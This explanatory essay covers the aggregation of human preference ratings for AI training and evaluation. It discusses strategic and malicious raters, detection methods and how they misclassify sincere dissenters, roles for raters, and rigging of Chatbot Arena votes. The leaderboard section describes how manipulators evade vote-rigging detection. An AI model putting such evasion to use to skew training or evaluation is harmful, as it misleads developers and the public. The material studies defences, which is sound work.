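If the raters are merely noisy, a defence such as using the median instead of the mean mainly reduces precision. Suppose 900 raters all honestly want the same level of caution and make independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 3. The mean then has a standard error of 0.1 and the median one of about 0.125. The developer would need about 57% more raters to get the same precision from the median, which is a modest expense if raters are cheap.

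The loss may be greater for reward models, because Kleine Buening and colleagues' median method fits each rater separately and so can't pool many people's comparisons to smooth out their errors. One part of the paper's bound on this loss grows in proportion to k/√n, where k is the number of raters and n is the number of comparisons from each. If a developer doubles the number of raters, each must supply four times as many comparisons to keep that part the same. Another part of the bound shrinks as raters join, and the true loss may be well below the bound, but the bound would give little assurance to a developer with thousands of raters who each judge a few dozen pairs.

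## Telling the kinds apart, and the honest rater who disagrees

A defence designed for one kind of rater can backfire when used against another, so a developer would like to know which kind she is dealing with. She often can't tell from the ratings alone.

### What one set of ratings can't show

Kleine Buening and colleagues model a strategic rater as someone who marks answers according to false preferences. The rater in the earlier example, who thought one answer was 1 point better but acted as if the gap were 3, picked it 95% of the time. A rater who sincerely thinks it is 3 points better would also pick it 95% of the time. The two raters are equally likely to produce any given sequence of marks, so no statistical test can tell them apart.

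Bayes' rule makes this precise:

odds that she is strategic, given her marks = odds beforehand × (probability of the marks if she is strategic / probability of the marks if she is sincere)

The two probabilities are equal, so the fraction is 1. If the developer believed that one in 20 people who rate like this is exaggerating, she should still believe it after 10,000 marks. The same goes for an attacker who rates exactly as a sincere person with unusual tastes would.

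The argument applies only to a single dataset collected under one aggregation rule. A developer who can vary the rule, or get information besides the marks, may be able to tell the kinds of rater apart more reliably.

### Evidence that can separate them

| Evidence | What it can reveal | Why it can mislead |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The same comparison shown twice | Carelessness | A careful rater who finds the answers equally good also changes her mark |
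| Check questions | Lack of skill or effort | A rater can be honest on the checks and lie elsewhere |
| Ratings before and after a rule change | Strategy | A strategic rater may have no reason to stop lying |
| Timing and links between accounts | Coordination | People who work together may also agree sincerely |

Repeated comparisons work best on pairs where most people have a clear preference. If a careful rater favours one answer only 70% of the time, she makes the same choice twice with probability 0.7² + 0.3² = 58%, not much better than a coin-tosser's 50%.

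The repeat must also use the same question and format. Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, had 33 computer science students judge pairs of answers from an Anthropic dataset twice. Once they scored each answer separately from 1 to 5, and once they chose the better of the two or neither. A student's two verdicts matched exactly on 60% of pairs, about as often as the verdicts of two different students who both compared the answers directly (59%). Most mismatches had "no preference" on one side, so students rarely contradicted themselves outright. The instructions deliberately left "quality" undefined, which probably made the verdicts less stable. Still, a developer who had treated these mismatches as carelessness would have dismissed many diligent people.

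A rule change is the most direct test for strategy. In the nine-rater example, if the developer uses the mean and the four raters above 5 respond strategically, the reports are

2, 3, 4, 4, 5, 8, 8, 10, 10

If she announces a switch to the median and those four become honest, their reports fall to 6, 6, 7 and 8. Raters who were already honest wouldn't change their reports, and neither would an attacker who wants 10 under either rule. She can therefore use this test to identify strategic raters, but not to tell attackers from sincere dissenters.

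This test can also miss strategic raters. The rater who wants 8 loses nothing under the median by still reporting 10, so she might keep doing it out of habit or to avoid being caught. Switching to a lottery that adopts one random rater's report is a sharper test, because her 10 could then be adopted when she wants 8. The developer also needs a comparison group that keeps the old rule, since opinions can change for other reasons. The raters also have to believe the announcement that the rule has changed.

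Timing and account data can show that raters aren't acting independently, for example when ten accounts opened in the same hour give identical marks on the same contested pairs. But this doesn't reveal what the account owners want, since ten colleagues who share an internet connection and a dislike of warnings might produce much the same data.

### Separating skill from intention

Some researchers have tried to infer motives from patterns across many ratings. Kurve, Miller and Kesidis (2013), in *Multicategory Crowdsourcing Accounting for Plurality in Worker Skill and Intention*, give each worker a skill level and an intention, which is either honest or malicious. Each task has a difficulty and one correct answer out of K. The chance that a worker can solve a task is

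1 / (1 + exp(−a × (skill − difficulty)))

where a sets how sharply the chance rises with skill. An honest worker who solves the task gives the correct answer, and a malicious one picks one of the wrong answers at random. Anyone who can't solve it guesses among all K.

Suppose there are five possible answers and a worker can solve 80% of the tasks. If he is honest, he is right 84% of the time, which is the 80% he solves plus a fifth of the rest. If he is malicious, he is right only 4% of the time. A worker with no skill is right 20% of the time whether he is honest or malicious, so the model can't distinguish the two. It can detect an attacker only if he has enough skill to do worse than chance.

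The method estimates the correct answers, skills, intentions and difficulties together, alternating as Dawid and Skene's method does. Tasks with known answers help if workers can't recognise them. Kurve and colleagues also propose a simpler version that needs no model of how people answer. It gives each worker a weight that rises when she agrees with the current winning answers and falls when she disagrees. A worker who mostly disagrees ends up with a negative weight, so her vote for an answer counts against it. In simulations where half the crowd guessed and a fifth was malicious, this cut the average number of wrong results from 34.2 under a simple vote to 16.8.

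The simulated attackers were easy to catch because they answered wrongly whenever they could. The paper describes a "crafty" attacker who is honest on easy tasks and lies only on harder ones, but the method wasn't tested against one. That attacker resembles someone who targets a single subject more closely than the simulated ones do.

### Looking for raters who don't fit

Traganitis and Giannakis (2021), in *Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing*, make almost no assumptions about how attackers behave but strong ones about honest raters. Honest raters must follow the Dawid–Skene model, which makes their errors independent given the true answer. They must also be better than random, and there must be more than K² of them with distinct error patterns, where K is the number of possible answers. That means at least five honest raters for two possible answers and at least ten for three. The attackers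 may collude, but they can't see the honest raters' responses.

The method is to measure how often each pair of raters agrees. Suppose two raters each agree with everyone else as often as a rater with a skill of 0.4 would, on the earlier scale from 0 for a coin-tosser to 1 for a perfect rater. They should then agree with each other 58% of the time, by the formula given with that scale. If they actually agree 95% of the time, something other than the true answer is making their ratings match.

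The algorithm uses a more general version of this pattern to sort the raters into two groups. It can't determine from the pattern which group is honest, so the developer has to either name one rater she trusts or assume that most raters are honest. With a trusted rater, the method can in principle work even when a large majority of the raters are attackers.

In simulations, the method found attackers almost perfectly when they gave the same wrong answer on half of the items and correct answers on the rest. When 30% of raters were attackers who imitated honest errors and corrupted only a small share of the items, it put everyone in one group and missed the attack. Accuracy also dipped on some real datasets with added attackers when only 10% of raters were malicious. The method is therefore best at finding large, blatant attacks, and it may miss a careful attacker who controls few raters or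 corrupts few items.

Both papers also assume that each item has one correct answer. If it doesn't, sincere dissenters who share an opinion can look like attackers. They disagree with the majority consistently, as a skilled attacker would, and agree with one another more than independent errors would explain. If the developer's trusted rater sides with the majority, the algorithm puts the dissenters in the other group.

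### Seven against three

Suppose ten raters compare many pairs of answers. In each pair, answer A includes a warning and answer B doesn't. Seven raters sincerely prefer A and three sincerely prefer B, but each marks the other answer by mistake 10% of the time. A developer fits a model that gives each rater a single accuracy p. On nearly every pair, most raters mark A, so the model treats A as correct. It then estimates that the seven are right 90% of the time and the other three only 10% of the time.

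If A and B are equally likely to be correct beforehand, each rater's vote has a weight of

log(p / (1 − p))

which is 2.20 for the seven and −2.20 for the three. The weight is zero for a coin-tosser and negative for anyone below one half. On a pair where the vote is seven to three, A gets 7 × 2.20 from its supporters. B gets 3 × (−2.20), which is the same as another 3 × 2.20 for A. The model therefore counts a seven-to-three split as ten to nil.

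The odds in favour of A are 9 to the power of 10, or about 3.5 billion to one. If the three dissenters had not voted, the odds would have been 9 to the power of 7, or about 4.8 million to one, so their votes for B made the developer more certain of A.

The damage can spread to questions on which nobody disagrees. Suppose 60% of the dissenters' comparisons are about warnings and the rest are about facts, where they are as accurate as everyone else. Their overall accuracy is 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 42%, which gives a weight of −0.32. When one of them marks the factually correct answer, the model treats that vote as slight evidence for the wrong one. If only 40% of their comparisons are about warnings, their accuracy is 58% and their votes count towards the answers they chose, but with about a seventh of the weight of the other raters' votes.

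A developer could limit this by setting negative weights to zero. She would lose the information that a consistent attacker accidentally provides, but she would not count a dissenter's vote as its opposite. She could also estimate each rater's accuracy separately for each subject, although that wouldn't help on the subject where people disagree.

Methods of scoring raters make different mistakes. In *Evaluating Crowdsourcing Participants in the Absence of Ground-Truth*, Subramanian, Rosales and colleagues (2016) trust raters whose labels are easy to predict from other people's. Someone who always contradicts the majority is as predictable as someone who always agrees with it. They least trust a rater whose labels are unrelated to the others', so a person who disagrees with the majority only on some subjects may score worse than one who disagrees on everything.

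Another approach drops the assumption that each item has one correct answer. *GPM* (Li, Ling and colleagues, 2020) describes the truth about each item as a distribution, such as 70% A and 30% B. A serious rater's mark is a random draw from that distribution, so a mark for B isn't an error. An unserious rater may answer at random, repeat one label or invert the right one.

This protects occasional dissent better than consistent dissent. Under the model, a serious rater has about a six-in-a-million chance (0.3^10) of choosing B on ten such items in a row, while a coin-tosser has about a one-in-1,000 chance. The model would therefore tend to class someone who firmly prefers B as unserious.

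*NUTMEG* (2025) describes a model that instead estimates separate answers for subgroups of raters. In tests, the model mostly recovered the right answers for both a majority and a minority that had a quarter as much data, and it estimated raters' competence about equally well in both groups. Its answers for the minority were still less accurate, because an item may have too few minority raters to tell an opinion from spam.

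### Whose ratings the filters remove

*Balancing Quality and Variation* (2025) offers evidence for the worry about dissenters. It tested three common ways of filtering out spammers on fairly subjective tasks. The filters rely on spammers answering more randomly than other people, but spammers were often less random, and most of them resembled good raters. Filtering could therefore remove people with minority opinions and leave the real spammers in.

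A filter that ignores politics can still remove more raters from one political group than another, depending on the dataset. *Rater Cohesion and Quality from a Vicarious Perspective* (2024) applied CrowdTruth, a method that scores raters partly by their agreement with others, to two sets of ratings of offensive content. In one, it removed 12 Republican-leaning raters, three Democratic-leaning and two independent. In the other, it removed eight or nine from each group. The numbers are small, and they don't show whether the 12 Republican-leaning raters were careless or just outnumbered.

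*The Consensus Trap* (2026), a review of research on data labelling, argues that cleaning data after collection often erases marginalised people's views a second time. Some of its evidence is about image and text filters, which excluded LGBTQ+ people and older women at higher rates than their share of the raw data. This evidence concerns a related problem and doesn't measure what happens to raters.

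A developer can still discard some ratings. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) proposes deciding task by task, treating disagreement as noise when it comes from mistakes or unclear instructions and as signal when it comes from the nature of the task. This is sensible, but it requires a judgment about the task that the developer can't get from the ratings.

### What a dissenting rating counts as

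That judgment depends on what the raters are there to do. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three roles. Raters may extend the designers' own judgment to cases the designers have no time for. They may provide evidence about facts or about what the public thinks. Or they may have authority, meaning that their decision gives the designers a reason to act because of whom the raters represent, even if the designers think the decision is wrong.

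The three marks for B mean something different in each role:

| Role of the raters | What the three marks for B are | What the developer should do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Extending the designers' judgment | Errors, if the designers prefer A | Overrule them, and replace raters who diverge too often |
| Evidence about a fact | Probably errors, if all ten are equally competent | Choose raters for expertise and check their agreement |
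| Evidence about public opinion | A sign that roughly 30% of people prefer B | Keep the share, and don't filter by agreement |
| Authority | Legitimate votes | Count them under a fair rule, even if they lose |

Even with authority, the three can be outvoted. Being outvoted doesn't make them wrong, and the developer can't dismiss them for it.

Developers have used more than one of these models. OpenAI's researchers wrote that they were aligning InstructGPT, an early assistant from 2022, to their own preferences, and they screened applicants partly by whether they agreed with the researchers at least 75% of the time. Coyne classes this as extension. That same year, Anthropic's researchers let workers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves and didn't screen them for agreement, which he classes as evidence.

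Problems arise when a developer mixes incompatible roles. If she says her raters speak for the public but removes those who disagree with her staff, the raters have no independent authority left. Coyne warns that this can also shift blame, because the developer appears to have handed responsibility to the public while keeping control. He also suggests that screening methods suited to extension can remove minority views when a developer uses them on questions that call for one of the other roles.

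His advice is to separate the qualities that raters judge and treat each differently. A company may choose its assistant's tone, so raters can apply the company's judgment to it. Judging a medication dose requires evidence about the facts, and judging offensiveness requires evidence about what the community thinks. Deciding whether an assistant should take a stand on a political controversy requires the authority to make that decision.

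This would settle many cases, but a warning about avalanches depends partly on facts (how dangerous the route is) and partly on values (how much adults should decide for themselves). A single mark for B doesn't show which part the rater disputes. Coyne also thinks raters have authority only if they are a random or representative group and the developer has agreed to be bound by them. Few groups of paid raters meet either condition, so a developer can rarely defend a contested result by saying the raters voted for it.

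How bad it is to rate strategically also depends on the rater's role. A rater who is supposed to apply the designers' judgment to new cases disobeys instructions if he pushes his own, and one who is supposed to give evidence misleads the developer if he misreports. But if raters have authority, misreporting resembles tactical voting, which many people consider legitimate in elections, and the better remedy may be a rule under which raters gain nothing by misreporting.

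### Votes on public leaderboards

Public chatbot leaderboards have to deal with all these kinds of rater at once. On Chatbot Arena, the best known, a visitor enters a prompt, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for one. The site fits a Bradley–Terry model to the votes and ranks the chatbots by the resulting scores. The votes are mainly used for evaluation, but researchers have also trained reward models on them.

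Zhao, Rush and Goyal (2024), in *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots*, divided bad votes into apathetic, adversarial and arbitrary ones. Apathetic voters click at random because they have no incentive to take care. Adversarial voters try to raise a chosen model's ranking. Arbitrary votes come from people who do their best on a question without a clear answer, so these votes include sincere dissent.

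In a test on 55,000 real votes, replacing 10% with random ones moved two of the three tracked models by five places. When 10% of the votes instead favoured one of the three, that model rose by at least four places. The models are now old, but the calculation doesn't depend on how capable they are. Adversarial voters could find their target even with the names hidden, because a developer can usually recognise its own model's answers.

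To study arbitrary votes, Zhao and colleagues gave four committed computer science students clear guidelines and unlimited time to judge answers to open-ended questions. The students' agreement was low on every quality they judged, and on some it was lower than chance would produce. A filter based on agreement would have flagged them along with people who clicked at random. Zhao and colleagues suggest comparing each user's overall ranking of the models instead, because people who disagree about single answers tend to agree more about which models are better. They also argue that arbitrary votes aren't noise, since a near-even split is evidence that two models are similar in quality.

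They don't list strategic voters, but a fan who sincerely thinks a model deserves a higher rank might vote for it even when its answer is worse. His votes could look exactly like those of someone the model's developer hired.

*Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (2025) tested countermeasures to rigging. Checks for repetitive votes and suspicious users could catch crude manipulation, but when the manipulators added some ordinary votes, the detection rate fell to 20% and they kept most of their gain. Filtering out votes that contradicted the models' usual win rates reduced the effect of the rigging but did not eliminate it.

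*Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) considers a manipulator who hides by following the public ranking whenever the target model isn't involved. One response is to publish a slightly altered ranking. Anyone who copies it makes unusual mistakes, which helps the site identify them. Larger alterations catch more manipulators but make the leaderboard less useful to everyone else. A rich attacker could still hire many real people, so the paper measures a defence by how much it raises the cost of an attack.

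*Leaderboard Hacking* (2026) recommends verified logins and a check for voters whose votes always help the same model, since honest votes should help some models and hurt others. It also recommends preventing people from viewing many comparisons and voting only on those that involve their target. These measures are weaker against a large group whose members each cast a few biased votes.

The same paper describes a kind of manipulation that needs no dishonest votes. Suppose a model wins 70% of comparisons on programming and 40% on everything else. If a fifth of the prompts are about programming, it wins 46% overall. If its supporters submit enough programming questions to raise that share to half, it wins 55%, even if they judge every answer honestly. Checking the voters for dishonesty wouldn't detect this. The site could keep the result at 46% by giving each subject a fixed weight, but it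 would then have to decide how much each subject should count.
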